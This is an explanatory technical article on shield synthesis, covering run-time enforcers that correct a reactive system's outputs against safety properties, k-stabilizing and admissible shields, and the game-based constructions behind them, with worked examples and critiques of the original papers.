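# Bettina Könighofer's early work on shield synthesis: correcting a system's outputs at run time

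## What a shield is for and what it must guarantee

Shield synthesis is a method from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that hardware or software meets its requirements. A shield is a small component that an algorithm builds from a list of safety rules. An engineer attaches it to a larger system, where it reads the system's inputs and outputs. At every time step, it passes on the system's output unless that would break a rule, in which case it overwrites the output. For example, a shield on a traffic light controller would change the signals only if the controller gave two crossing roads a green light at once.

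Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and Robert Könighofer of Graz University of Technology and Chao Wang of Virginia Tech introduced the method in *Shield Synthesis*, presented in 2015 at TACAS, a conference on tools for building and analysing systems. Their names are in alphabetical order, so the paper gives no basis for crediting any single idea to one of them. The same is true of a 2016 paper on a second kind of shield, by Laura Humphrey, the two Könighofers and Ufuk Topcu. The longer journal article that followed, *Shield synthesis* (2017), lists Bettina Könighofer first and the other six (Mohammed Alshiekh, Bloem, Humphrey, Robert Könighofer, Topcu and Wang) alphabetically. Being listed first in this way usually marks the main author of a paper, but not the source of each idea in it.

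### The problem of 2015

Hardware engineers who wanted certainty about a circuit had two main tools, model checking and reactive synthesis. Model checking proves that a finished design satisfies a given property by systematically searching its possible behaviour. For a complex circuit, this search can be too large for any computer. Model checking also needs the source code, and chip makers often buy blocks of circuitry (IP cores) from other firms without it. In reactive synthesis, the engineer writes a specification and an algorithm constructs a circuit that provably meets it. The specification has to describe every aspect of the circuit, and Bloem and colleagues remark that writing one can be as hard as building the circuit by hand. Synthesis also requires heavy computation, which *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019), a later paper that extends shields from on/off signals to real-valued ones,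 attributes to the doubly exponential complexity of full synthesis. This means that the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

A shield avoids both obstacles because it enforces only a few critical properties, which the engineer writes down, and leaves the rest of the behaviour to the existing design. The synthesis algorithm never looks at the design, so neither its size nor its missing source code matters. Bloem and colleagues add that an inspector could certify the shield, or the procedure that generates it, instead of the complex design, and that this certification would remain valid if the design later changed. By 2017 the motivation had widened to include systems that keep adapting through machine learning, which nobody can fully model in advance, and verified systems that encounter hardware faults or unexpected human inputs.

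All this depends on the list of critical properties being short and well chosen. A shield offers no protection against a danger the list omits. Synthesis time doesn't depend on the complexity of the design, but in the 2017 analysis it is exponential in the number of states needed to express the properties. Könighofer and her coauthors respond that critical properties tend to be simple, which is plausible for circuits but remains an assumption about the application.

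### A crossing with two roads

Könighofer and colleagues explain the basic terms with a traffic light controller for two crossing roads. It shows each road red (r) or green (g), so it has four possible outputs, rr, rg, gr and gg, where the first letter is for the first road. The controller may be complex and use car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, but only two rules are critical. gg must never occur, and the lights must not change between gr and rg without passing through rr.

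Such a controller is a reactive system, a machine that reads an input and gives an output at every time step, without end. The papers call the system behind the shield "the design". Both rules are safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. Formally, if a finite run violates a safety property, every continuation of that run violates it too. "The first road eventually gets a green light" is a liveness property instead, because the green light may still come however long the road has waited.

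A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that expresses safety properties in a form an algorithm can use. It follows the inputs and outputs and enters an unsafe state when they violate a property. The automaton for the crossing has three safe states. In F the first road has green, in S the second road has green, and in N neither does. Each output of the controller moves the automaton as follows.

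| Current state | rr | gr | rg | gg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | N | F | error | error |
| N | N | F | S | error |
| S | N | error | S | error |

The algorithm treats the automaton as a safety game to work out which outputs a shield must stop. In each round the environment picks an input, then the system picks an output, and the automaton moves. The system wins if it stays in safe states forever. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can stay safe whatever inputs follow, and an output is wrong if it takes the automaton out of that region. At the crossing, the winning region is F, N and S, because rr is a safe output in all three, so an output is wrong only if it leads directly to the error state.

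That is not always so, and both papers show this with a small automaton. It has one input i and one output o, each either true or false, and three states: r0, r1 and the unsafe rx. The automaton stays in r0 while o equals i and moves to r1 when they differ. In r1 the output no longer has any effect, and a true input leads to rx. The system has not yet broken a rule when the automaton reaches r1, but r1 is already outside the winning region, which contains only r0.

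A shield can overwrite o but not i. It must therefore act in r0, by making o equal to i, while the unsafe state is still at least two moves away. Waiting until r1 would be too late. The shield may therefore correct an output that would have done no harm, since the environment might never have sent the fatal input. The definition of a wrong output uses the worst case over future inputs because the guarantee has to cover every input sequence.

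### Why earlier enforcers do not fit

Computer scientists had studied run-time enforcement long before 2015, largely for software security. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) described monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy, and proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A circuit cannot be terminated this way, because it must keep producing outputs. A traffic light, for example, must show something at the next tick of the clock. Schneider recognized a similar problem with rules that set a deadline in seconds, which a monitor cannot enforce because stopping the program does not stop time.

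Schneider also considered a milder response, in which the program is notified of its error and substitutes another step. This is impossible under some policies, because a run can reach a point where no acceptable step remains. The same problem could arise for a shield at any step, so its outputs must keep the automaton inside the winning region, where a safe next output always exists.

Two other lines of work gave the enforcer more freedom than Schneider's monitors have. The edit automata of Ligatti, Bauer and Walker suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, let the enforcer hold actions in a buffer and release them once it has shown the execution to be safe. Bloem and colleagues reject both approaches for reactive systems because a shield must correct an output in the time step when it appears,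 without knowing what comes next, and cannot add or delete time steps. It can only replace outputs, and *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) accordingly classes shields as "action replacement transducers".

The enforcer most similar to the shield came shortly afterwards. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, which appeared at the SPIN symposium in 2017, also rule out halting and delay, but their enforcer can alter inputs as well as outputs. It checks the input and, if necessary, alters it before the program reads it, then checks the program's output. In their pacemaker example, it edits the input whenever signals from the atrium and the ventricle arrive together, and edits the output whenever the pacemaker would pace both at once.

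An enforcer that can change inputs can stay safe from some states where a shield cannot. In the automaton with r0, r1 and rx, this enforcer could let a mismatch between o and i pass and then, in r1, change a true input to false. Pinisetty and colleagues require only that each safe state have some pair of input and output that leads to another safe state, whereas a shield needs a suitable output for every input. However, the property then holds for the edited inputs, which may no longer match the outside world. That seems reasonable in the cases they have in mind, where a broken sensor or an attacker produced the original value, but much less so when the original value was accurate.

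Their comparison with the 2015 shield also contains a mistake. They write that a shield may deviate from the property for some steps after an error. In fact, the shield may deviate from the design's output during those steps, but the property holds throughout.

### Correctness and minimal interference

A shield must guarantee correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that the shielded system satisfies the specification whatever the design does. In the papers' notation, this is D ∘ S ⊨ φ for every design D, where φ is the specification and D ∘ S is the design with the shield S attached behind it. Minimal interference, which the 2017 paper calls "minimum deviation", means that the shield deviates from the design only if necessary and as little as possible.

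Correctness alone is easy to achieve. A circuit that ignores the controller and keeps both lights red always satisfies both rules of the crossing, but no car ever gets through. Bloem and colleagues warn against this kind of hard-wiring. The design may have many useful properties that φ does not specify, such as good traffic flow, and the shield should preserve them as far as it can.

Their own version of the crossing shows what a restrained correction looks like. It joins a highway and a farm road, and has an extra input p that is true when an emergency vehicle approaches, in which case both lights must be red. Let h and f be true when the controller gives green to the highway and the farm road respectively. If the rule about changing lights is left out for the moment, two formulas suffice for the corrected outputs h′ and f′:

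h′ = ¬p ∧ h

f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f

When an emergency vehicle is on its way, both formulas are false, so both lights are red. Otherwise, the formulas change gg to gr and leave the other three outputs unchanged. Such formulas can't express the rule about changing lights, because whether gr is allowed depends on what the lights showed a moment earlier. To enforce that rule, the shield needs memory, which the automaton provides.

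"As little as possible" is harder to pin down than correctness, and the two papers do it differently. The 2015 definition compares two distances. One measures how far the shield's sequence of outputs is from the design's; it starts at zero and grows at each step where they differ. The other measures how badly the design's behaviour violates the specification, and is zero if there is no violation. An optimal shield must satisfy φ and must also keep

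distance(design's outputs, shield's outputs) ≤ distance(specification, design's behaviour).

A shield may therefore make only small corrections for small violations, and it must not correct a design that obeys the rules. Bloem and colleagues derive from this that an optimal shield never deviates before a violation is unavoidable. If it did, the distance between the outputs would be above zero and could not shrink again, but the design might still go on to satisfy the whole specification, which would make the right-hand side zero.

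The framework is general, since an engineer can choose the distances to suit the application, but it does not quite fit the shields that the paper goes on to build. The general definition requires every step at which the outputs differ to increase the distance between them. For these shields, both distances take only the values zero and infinity, and a deviation soon after an error adds nothing. The 2015 shields therefore do not meet the letter of the 2015 definition of an optimal shield. This does not affect the construction, but the definition clearly needed repair.

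Könighofer and colleagues dropped both distances in 2017. They instead required the shield to return the design's outputs unchanged if the design's trace (its sequence of inputs and outputs) is not wrong. A machine that meets this condition and ensures correctness for any design is a shield. A circuit hard-wired to show red lights fails the condition as soon as the controller sends a permissible gr and the circuit shows rr instead. They also dropped a 2015 option that let the shield rely on properties already proved for the design, which none of the 2015 experiments had used.

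*Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) returns to measuring deviation. It lets the engineer state a hard constraint on deviation, which the shield must always satisfy, and adds a soft constraint based on the Hamming distance, the number of output signals that differ, to keep the total deviation low.

### Two shields and one error

The drawback of the 2017 definition's simplicity is that it requires only correctness of the shield after the first wrong output. Könighofer and colleagues show the consequence with two shields for the crossing, SA and SB, which receive the same five outputs from a faulty controller.

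| Step | Controller sends | SA passes on | SB passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rr | rr | rr |
| 2 | gg (wrong) | rg (changed) | rr (changed) |
| 3 | gr | rr (changed) | gr |
| 4 | gr | gr | gr |
| 5 | rr | rr | rr |

In step 1 both shields pass rr on, and the automaton is in N. In step 2 the controller sends gg, which is wrong, and a shield may replace it with rg, gr or rr. SA chooses rg, which gives the second road green and moves the automaton to S. In step 3 the controller sends gr, which may follow rr but not rg, so SA has to replace it with rr. SA lets the controller's gr through in step 4, after deviating twice for one error. SB instead replaces gg with rr in step 2, which keeps the automaton in N. The gr of step 3 then passes unchanged, so SB deviates once.

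SB's choice is better in general, not only on this run. From N, the shield can copy the controller whether it continues with rr, gr or rg. A shield that replaced gg with gr would also have deviated only once here, but it would have had to deviate again if the controller had continued with rg. The enforcer of Pinisetty and colleagues picks a safe replacement at random, so on this run it could do as well as SB or as badly as SA.

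SA and SB both count as shields because they keep the lights safe and don't change the outputs of a faultless controller. A machine that copied the controller until the first gg and then showed red on both roads forever would also count. To exclude it, a definition has to limit the recovery phase, which is the period, starting with a wrong output, when the shield may deviate from the controller. The 2015 paper uses k-stabilization, which limits this phase to at most k consecutive steps, including the step of the error. On this run, SB needs k = 1 and SA needs k = 2.

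## Building a k-stabilizing shield from a safety automaton

SB recovered from one gg in a single step, but that was one run of one controller. A 1-stabilizing shield must recover that quickly from every error, on every run of every design. An algorithm can determine whether this is possible from the safety automaton alone, by treating recovery as a game in which the shield plays against the environment and the design.

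### Errors and intended outputs

Könighofer and colleagues base their definition on transmission errors. The design computes a correct output, a fault replaces it with a wrong one, and the design continues as if the correct output had gone through. Each faulty run therefore corresponds to an intended run that has the same inputs, breaks no rule and differs only at the steps where an error occurred. The shield receives only the faulty run.

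Let f be the sequence of outputs that the shield receives, s the sequence that it passes on, and E the set of steps at which f contains an error. A shield is k-stabilizing if, for every intended run and every way of inserting errors into it, s obeys the specification and

s[j] ≠ f[j] only if 0 ≤ j − i < k for some error step i in E.

After each wrong output, the shield's output may differ from the design's for at most k consecutive steps, whatever the design was meant to do. The condition in the 2017 paper is j − i ≤ k, which allows one step too many, because the paper's text includes the step of the error in the k steps.

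The definition of k-stabilization does not limit how often the design may err. Each new error gives the shield another k steps in which it may deviate, even during a recovery phase. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* restates k-stabilization as a logical formula that bounds the deviation only while the design makes no error, so a design that errs at every step can keep the shield deviating forever. In k-resilience, an earlier notion by Ehlers and Topcu that Bloem and colleagues mention for comparison, k is instead the number of faults in a burst that a system can tolerate.

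### The violation monitor

Critical properties usually come as separate automata, one for each rule, so the algorithm first combines them into a single automaton, the "synchronous product". A state of the product records the current state of each original automaton and is safe only if all of those states are safe. At the crossing, the rule against gg needs one safe state and the rule about changing lights needs three, so the product has three safe states, F, N and S.

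The algorithm first solves the safety game to find the winning region W, because a shield may interfere only when an output would leave W. It then builds a violation monitor from this automaton, which follows the design's uncorrected outputs and registers errors. Deciding what to do after an error is harder, because it is not yet clear which state the controller will continue from. For example, if the first road has green and the controller sends gg, the intended output may have been gr or rr. The controller will continue from F in one case and from N in the other.

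The monitor therefore tracks both. Each of its states is a set of automaton states, a technique known as subset construction, and two rules update the set at every step:

- If the output keeps at least one tracked state inside W, there is no error. The monitor moves to the successors that lie in W and drops the rest.
- If the output takes every tracked state out of W, there is an error. The monitor then tracks all states in W that some output could have reached from the tracked states under the current input.

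Bloem and colleagues describe this as "innocent until proved guilty". Suppose the controller sends gg from F and then rg. The rg would be a second error if the controller had intended gr, but it is correct if the controller had intended rr, so the monitor counts only one error. Earlier work on robust synthesis, by a group that included Bloem and both Könighofers, used heuristics and user input to choose a single state from which to continue. A wrong choice could make a correct output look like an error. However, tracking several states makes the shield's task harder, because the shield must be ready to copy every output that fits any of them.

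A second error can even reduce the uncertainty. In the 2015 version of the crossing, suppose the farm road has green and the controller sends gg, so the monitor tracks "farm road green" and "both red". An emergency vehicle then approaches and the controller sends rg. This is wrong from both states, and the only correct output is rr, so the monitor now tracks only "both red".

The monitor also uses a flag, d, to record whether the shield is in a recovery phase. A wrong output raises the flag, and the shield lowers it by sending an extra signal, z, in a step where the design makes no error. The shield needs to control when to lower the flag because the uncertainty may last for different lengths of time. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two outputs and three safe states, here called A, B and C. In A the outputs must match. If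 both are false the automaton stays in A, and if both are true it moves to B. In B and C both outputs must be true, and the automaton moves from B to C and from C to A. If only one output is true in A, the monitor tracks both A and B. As long as the design then keeps both outputs true, the tracked set cycles through {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} and never shrinks to one state. In this example the shield sends z only when a single state remains.

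Humphrey and colleagues used a counter with the values 0, 1 and 2 where the 2017 paper uses a flag. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), which presents the same construction in five steps, also uses the counter.

### From a safety game to a Büchi game

The deviation monitor has only two states, t0 and t1. It is in t0 if the shield copied the design's output in the last step, and in t1 if the shield changed that output.

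The algorithm now combines both monitors with the safety automaton into a new safety game. A game state (u, t, q) consists of the violation monitor's state u (the tracked set and the flag), the deviation monitor's state t, and the state q that the automaton has reached under the shield's own outputs. The game needs both u and q because, after a correction, the design may continue from a different state than the one the lights actually show. In each round the opponent picks an input i and a design output o, and the shield answers with its own output o′ and the signal z. The game then moves to

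(δᵘ(u, i, o, z), δᵗ(t, o, o′), δ(q, i, o′)),

where δᵘ, δᵗ and δ are the transition functions of the violation monitor, the deviation monitor and the automaton. Since the opponent chooses the design's outputs freely, a strategy that wins this game works for every design.

A game state is safe if q is in W and, whenever the flag is down, t is t0. The condition on q ensures correctness, and the condition on t prevents the shield from changing anything outside a recovery phase. Solving the game produces a permissive strategy, which keeps, for each situation, every answer from which the shield can stay safe forever. The next stage chooses among these answers.

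The safety game alone still admits the machine that shows red forever after the first gg. This machine never sends z, so the flag stays up and its deviations remain legal. To rule it out, Könighofer and colleagues add a Büchi condition, which requires a winning play to visit a set of accepting states infinitely often. Here the accepting states are those with the flag down, so the shield must end every recovery phase.

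Taken literally, this condition is too strong. A controller can keep the flag up forever by sending gg at every step, so no shield for the crossing could win the game as printed in the 2017 paper. The definition of k-stabilization is weaker, because every new error starts a new period of k steps. The game can be fixed by treating a new error as the end of the old recovery phase and restarting the count there. The paper's variant with a fail-safe mode avoids the problem instead by making that mode an accepting state.

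### Why the solution gives the smallest k

To solve the Büchi game, the algorithm works backwards from the accepting states. It first collects the states from which the shield can force the flag down in one step, whatever the opponent does, then those from which the shield needs at most two steps, and so on. A state's attractor number is the round in which the algorithm adds it.

Suppose the state just after an error has attractor number i. The flag resets after at most i further steps, and the shield must copy the design's output in the last of them. The shield therefore deviates for at most i steps in total: the step of the error and at most i − 1 steps after it.

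At each step, including the one where the error occurs, the shield picks an output that leads to the lowest attractor number available. No other shield can guarantee a faster recovery from the same state. The permissive strategy keeps every output that a correct shield could give, and if one of them guaranteed a faster recovery, the state would have joined the attractor in an earlier round. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that this shield is k-stabilizing for the smallest possible k. Their proof relies on the known result that winning strategies of this kind are "subgame optimal", which means they are as fast as possible from every state, not only from the start.

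The "infinitely often" condition alone would allow recovery phases of 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on, as long as each one ended. Bloem and colleagues explain in the appendix to the extended version of their paper why the algorithm still guarantees a fixed limit. A shield whose recovery phases kept growing would need unlimited memory, but the algorithm builds a memoryless strategy, in which each answer depends only on the current game state and the opponent's latest move. The game has finitely many states, so a recovery phase with more steps than there are states would pass through some state twice. The opponent could then repeat the same moves forever and keep the flag up, which a winning strategy rules out.

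### The crossing, worked by hand

The crossing is small enough to work through by hand. Applying the two update rules to its automaton gives the following violation monitor. Each entry shows the new tracked set, and "error" marks an output that fits none of the previously tracked states.

| Tracked states | rr | gr | rg | gg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | N | F | error: F, N | error: F, N |
| N | N | F | S | error: F, N, S |
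| S | N | error: N, S | S | error: N, S |
| F, N | N | F | S | error: F, N, S |
| N, S | N | F | S | error: F, N, S |
| F, N, S | N | F | S | error: F, N, S |

After an error, any output except gg reduces the tracked set to a single state, so the uncertainty lasts for only one step unless the controller errs again. (Könighofer and colleagues follow a run with two gg in a row and then rr, and print F as the resulting state. In their automaton rr always leads to N, and the corresponding table in the 2015 paper agrees.)

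Suppose the first road has green and the controller outputs gg. The monitor sets the flag and tracks states F and N. The shield can output gr, which keeps its own state q at F, or rr, which moves q to N.

If the shield outputs gr, it can copy a following rr or gr, but a following rg, which is correct if the controller was meant to send rr before, forces a second deviation. The shield's best output is then rr, which leaves q at N and the controller in S. From S the controller can correctly send only rr or rg, and the shield can copy both. The attractor number after the shield outputs gr is therefore 2.

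If the shield outputs rr instead, q is N, and from N it can copy every correct output that can follow: rr, gr or rg. The attractor number is 1. A further gg would be a new error, and the shield would again output rr.

The shield handles the other errors the same way. From S, a wrong gr or gg leaves N and S in the tracked set, and from N, a wrong gg leaves all three states. In each case rr takes the shield to N, where it can copy whatever correct output comes next. Hence k = 1, and no shield can achieve a smaller k, because every error requires at least one change. The finished shield copies every correct output and replaces every wrong one with rr. It needs only three states, one each for F, N and S, because after a correction it can behave as it does in N.

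### The 2015 procedure

Bloem and colleagues fixed k before building the game. Their violation monitor replaces the flag with a counter from 0 to k. An error sets the counter to k, every later step without an error lowers it by one, and the shield may deviate only while it is above zero. Since this builds the time limit into the rules, a safety game is enough and the shield needs no signal z. The tool tries k = 1, then 2, then 3, and stops at the first game the shield can win or at a user-set limit. The standard version also switches to a fail-safe mode after a second error during recovery, but Bloem and colleagues explain how to restart the counter instead.

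The procedure could also use properties that the design is known to satisfy. Another monitor checks these properties, and if the design breaks one, the shield may output anything from then on. This freedom can lead to a smaller circuit, but if the engineer is wrong that the design satisfies these properties, the shield no longer guarantees even the critical ones.

After an error, the usual monitor tracks only the states that a correct output could have reached, on the assumption that a correct output was intended. Bloem and colleagues note that it could instead track all states, which would cover a design whose internal state is also wrong. They do not test this variation, and the larger set of states can only make recovery harder.

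If the shield cannot win the game with the counter for k = 5, it may still win for k = 6, or there may be no finite k for which it wins, as is the case for some specifications. The appendix to the extended version solves this problem with a Büchi game, whose counter has three values regardless of k. If the shield cannot win that game, no larger k will help. If it can, the algorithm also gives a value of k. The algorithm has an inner loop and an outer loop, and the number of passes through the inner loop during the last pass of the outer loop is the maximum length of a recovery phase. Bloem and colleagues still suggested trying to lower this value with the safety games. The 2017 paper makes the Büchi game the main procedure and drops this search, because it proves that k is already minimal.

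### What the construction costs

The size of the 2017 game follows from its parts. If the safety automaton has |Q| states, there are 2^|Q| possible tracked sets, two values of the flag, two states of the deviation monitor and |Q| values of q, so the game has at most

m = (2 · 2^|Q|) · 2 · |Q|

states. The crossing has |Q| = 4, counting the error state, which gives 256. For |Q| = 23, the largest automaton in the 2017 tests on a bus controller, the limit is about 770 million.

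The 2017 paper gives a running time of O(|Q|³ · 2^|Q|), but its proof does not support this bound. The proof allows for m² edges between the m states and uses a Büchi game algorithm that takes time proportional to states times edges, which is m³. Cubing m gives O(|Q|³ · 2^(3|Q|)), whereas the printed bound cubes |Q| but not 2^|Q|. When |Q| is 23, the two bounds differ by a factor of 2^46, or about 70 trillion. Humphrey and colleagues give an even smaller bound, O(2^|Q|), which does not follow from their proof either.

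The bound in the 2015 paper matches its proof. If no properties of the design have already been proved, the bound is O(k² · |Q|² · 2^(2|Q|)) for a single safety game. The corrected bound for the Büchi game is higher, which fits the remark by Bloem and colleagues that solving a Büchi game is "potentially more expensive". Comparing the printed formulas would give the wrong impression that the Büchi game had reduced the computation needed for synthesis with large automata.

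These are all worst cases, and real games can be far smaller. Only 6 of the 16 possible tracked sets occur at the crossing. One property in the 2017 tests has an automaton with 259 states. No computer could list its 2^259 subsets, but the tool built a shield for it in under a minute. The number of subsets that occur depends on how much uncertainty an error creates, which an engineer cannot tell from the number of states.

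These formulas do not depend on the size of the design, but adding one state to the safety automaton more than doubles the upper bound on the size of the game.

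## When quick recovery cannot be guaranteed

At the crossing, a shield can always recover in one step. For some other specifications, the shield cannot win the Büchi game, so it cannot guarantee any limit on the length of the recovery phase. Even where a limit exists, a k-stabilizing shield may stop limiting its deviations after a second error, destroy useful behaviour that the specification leaves out, or deviate more often than it has to.

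### Specifications with no finite k

Bloem and colleagues give a small example in the appendix to the extended version of their paper. A design with two outputs, o1 and o2, must send either "o1 and not o2" at every step or "not o1" at every step. A design can easily obey this rule by choosing one option and keeping to it.

Suppose the design's first output is "o1 and o2", which fits neither option. The shield has to replace it, and the replacement commits the shielded system to one of the two options. If the shield sends "o1 and not o2", the design may continue with "not o1" forever, and if the shield sends "not o1", the design may continue with "o1 and not o2" forever. Either way, the design has made only one error, but the shield can never copy the design's output again, because changing options would break the rule. This can happen only if the error is in the first step. After one correct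 output the choice is settled, and the shield can correct any later error in one step.

The problem also occurs in realistic specifications. Könighofer and colleagues tested nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection, and reported that three of them have no k-stabilizing shield. The 2015 tool had run for an hour on each of the three without an answer. One of these results is doubtful, because Wu, Zeng and Wang, in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* (2016), list a k-stabilizing shield for the same rules, which the 2015 method took 67 minutes to build. The automaton has 12 states in both papers, and neither explains the difference.

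Humphrey and colleagues encountered the problem while planning missions for a drone. Their design consists of a human operator and planning software, and it outputs the next waypoint for the drone's autopilot. One of their six rules allows the drone to fly only between directly connected waypoints, and another requires it to leave a restricted zone within two time steps.

The operator wants to watch loc12, which lies inside the zone. The planner sends the drone from loc3 to loc11 and on to loc12, then orders it to stay there. Staying would break the rule about the zone, so the shield sends the drone to loc15 instead, while the planner continues as if the drone were still at loc12. When the operator asks for loc13, the planner orders a direct flight. Loc15 has no direct connection to loc13, so the shield sends the drone to loc14 first. If the operator then asks for loc12 again, the shield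 has to send the drone back to loc15. The drone may never catch up with the position the planner assumes, so no k-stabilizing shield exists.

Part of the difficulty comes from the formal model, in which the design sends its outputs to the shield and receives nothing back. In the control system that Humphrey and colleagues describe, the autopilot does report the drone's position to the ground station. A planner that used these reports could correct its assumption, but a shield must work for every design, including those that ignore the reports.

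### Admissible shields

The Büchi game models the design as an opponent that will do anything to prevent recovery. An operator isn't trying to prevent it, and Humphrey and colleagues use this in their admissible shield. Where the shield can force recovery, it does so in as few steps as possible, like a k-stabilizing shield. Where it can't, it chooses a correction that would allow the fastest recovery if the design happened to help. For example, suppose the drone is at loc14 but the planner assumes it is at loc13. If the operator orders the drone to stay at loc13, the drone can catch up and the deviation ends.

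The name comes from game theory. One strategy dominates another if it never takes longer to reach the end of recovery, whatever the opponent does, and is faster in at least one case. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. The algorithm builds the same Büchi game as before and then computes an admissible strategy in three steps, following a method that Faella published in 2009:

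1. It solves the Büchi game, which gives the states from which the shield can force recovery and a winning strategy for those states.
2. In those states, it deletes every move that the winning strategy does not use. All other states keep all their moves.
3. It lets the shield choose the inputs and the design's outputs as well as its own, and solves the game again. With no opponent left, the solution is a shortest route to recovery.

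At run time the design makes its own choices again, and it may leave this route. Neither paper specifies what the shield should do then. The natural rule is to pick, at every step, the output that leads to the state with the shortest remaining route.

On a map with 15 waypoints, the shortest possible recovery took between five and seven steps, depending on which rules the shield enforced. An unlucky series of commands can make the deviation last forever. The user gives up only the bound on how long the deviation lasts. Every move in the game comes from the permissive strategy of the safety game, so the shielded system always stays safe, and the shield still copies the outputs of a design that makes no errors.

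Even with the design's cooperation, a shield can't always recover from a wrong guess. In the example with o1 and o2, recovery is impossible because no correct behaviour of the design leads from one option to the other. The two papers differ on whether an admissible shield may take this risk. The 2016 definition requires that recovery be possible for some output that the design might have intended. The formal definition of 2017 requires it for every such output, which rules out an admissible shield for this example, but the explanation below it again uses the word "some". The algorithm matches the weaker definition, so it will produce a shield here without any assurance that the shield can recover from a wrong guess.

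### A second error during recovery

The standard k-stabilizing shield of 2015 tolerates one error per recovery phase. If a second error arrives before the phase ends, the shield enters a fail-safe mode and never leaves it. It still enforces the safety properties, but it no longer has to follow the design. Bloem and colleagues justify this by assuming that errors are rare. The assumption is weak when one fault produces several wrong outputs in a row.

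Wu and colleagues call this a burst error and illustrate it with a design that has one input and two outputs. The output 11 is wrong whenever the input is 0, and 00 is wrong in one of the automaton's two safe states. Their run has two errors in a row, and the input is 0 in every step shown here.

| Step | Design sends | 2-stabilizing shield passes on | Burst-error shield passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
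| 3 | 11 (wrong) | 01 | 01 |
| 4 | 11 (wrong) | 01 | 01 |
| 5 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 7 | 00 | 01 | 00 |
| 8 | 00 | 01 | 00 |

The 2-stabilizing shield enters its fail-safe mode after step 4 and sends 01 from then on, although the design has recovered. But the example is unfair to the 2015 method. Wu and colleagues write that this specification has no 1-stabilizing shield, but the automaton they print has one, which replaces every wrong output with 10. It can then copy any correct output the design sends next. On this run it would deviate only in steps 3 and 4, and it would not enter the fail-safe mode, because 1-stabilizing shields of the 2015 type never do.

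In their tests, the 2015 method produced shields that could handle bursts for 13 of 27 specifications. The 14 it failed on were all for the bus arbiter. The burst-error shield handled bursts for all 27. It has no fail-safe mode and no recovery phase, so it must copy the design's output at every step where the design makes no error.

This result depends partly on what counts as an error. The 2015 monitor registers a second error only if an output is wrong from all the states it tracks, while the monitor of Wu and colleagues registers one if the output is wrong from at least one of them. Their shield therefore changes some outputs that a 2015 shield would have to accept as correct, and these changes do not count as slow recovery. The new shields were also usually larger, with the number of states rising from 753 to 27,338 in the most extreme case.

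Humphrey and colleagues removed the fail-safe mode differently. Their monitor treats a second error like the first, and recovery starts again. The shield can then handle errors at any frequency and recover once they stop, if the specification and the design allow it.

Könighofer and colleagues made this the normal case in 2017 and kept the fail-safe mode as an option. The 2017 fail-safe mode is stricter than the 2015 one because the recovery flag is still set in the step after an error, so two wrong outputs in a row trigger it even if k is 1. At the crossing, a controller that sent gg twice would permanently lose its influence on the lights, whereas the 2015 shield would show red twice and then copy the controller again.

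In the bus arbiter tests, making the shield handle repeated errors, with no fail-safe mode, raised the smallest possible k from 1 to 5 for one set of rules and from 2 to 5 for two others. It also changed the size of the circuit, which grew from 2,901 logic gates to 49,840 for one common type of property but shrank from 890 to 150 for another. Könighofer and colleagues concluded that for the bus arbiter, the fail-safe mode saved too little synthesis time to justify losing the ability to recover.

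### Corrections that destroy liveness

Könighofer and colleagues use an arbiter to show that a shield can do lasting harm even if it recovers immediately. The arbiter has one input, r, for requests and two outputs, a1 and a2, which grant resources 1 and 2. The design grants each resource infinitely often, so it satisfies two liveness properties. The shield enforces a safety rule that certain requests must lead to exactly one grant.

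| Step | Request | Arbiter grants | Shield passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | yes | both (wrong) | resource 2 |
| 3 | no | nothing | nothing |
| 4 | yes | both (wrong) | resource 2 |

The pattern then repeats forever. Each deviation lasts one step, the minimum, but the shield always removes the grant of resource 1, so whoever is waiting for that resource never gets it.

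The example works only if the design keeps making errors forever. Whether something happens infinitely often does not depend on any finite part of a run. If the design stops making errors, a k-stabilizing shield without a fail-safe mode eventually copies its outputs forever, so such a property still holds. The other shields don't guarantee this. An admissible shield may continue to deviate after the last error, and Wu and colleagues point out that a shield in fail-safe mode could refuse every request to a bus from then on.

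Adding the liveness properties to the shield's specification would not help. A shield may deviate only when a violation has become unavoidable, and here that never happens, because the design may still grant resource 1 later. Könighofer and colleagues therefore require only that the shielded system satisfy the liveness properties if the design satisfies them on its own.

To build such a shield, they replace the Büchi game with a Streett game. Its winning condition consists of pairs of sets of states, (E, F). For each pair, a play that visits E infinitely often must also visit F infinitely often. The game has two pairs:

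- The shielding pair makes the shield end its recovery phases. E contains all states and F contains those in which the recovery flag is down, so this pair repeats the Büchi condition.
- The liveness-preservation pair compares the design with the shield. The algorithm runs the automata for the liveness properties twice, once on the design's outputs and once on the shield's. If the design satisfies all the properties, the shield's outputs must satisfy them all as well.

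A shield for the arbiter can win this game by alternately removing the two grants. It needs one extra bit of memory to record which grant it removed last. Winning strategies for Streett games may need such memory, unlike those for Büchi games.

The second pair is weaker than the definition it is meant to implement. Könighofer and colleagues define a liveness-preserving shield as one that preserves any listed liveness property the design satisfies, but the pair compares the properties only as a group. If the arbiter never granted resource 2, the shield could win the game without ever granting resource 1. A separate pair for each property would fix this but make the game harder to solve. The paper reports no experiments with liveness-preserving shields.

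### Measuring more than the longest deviation

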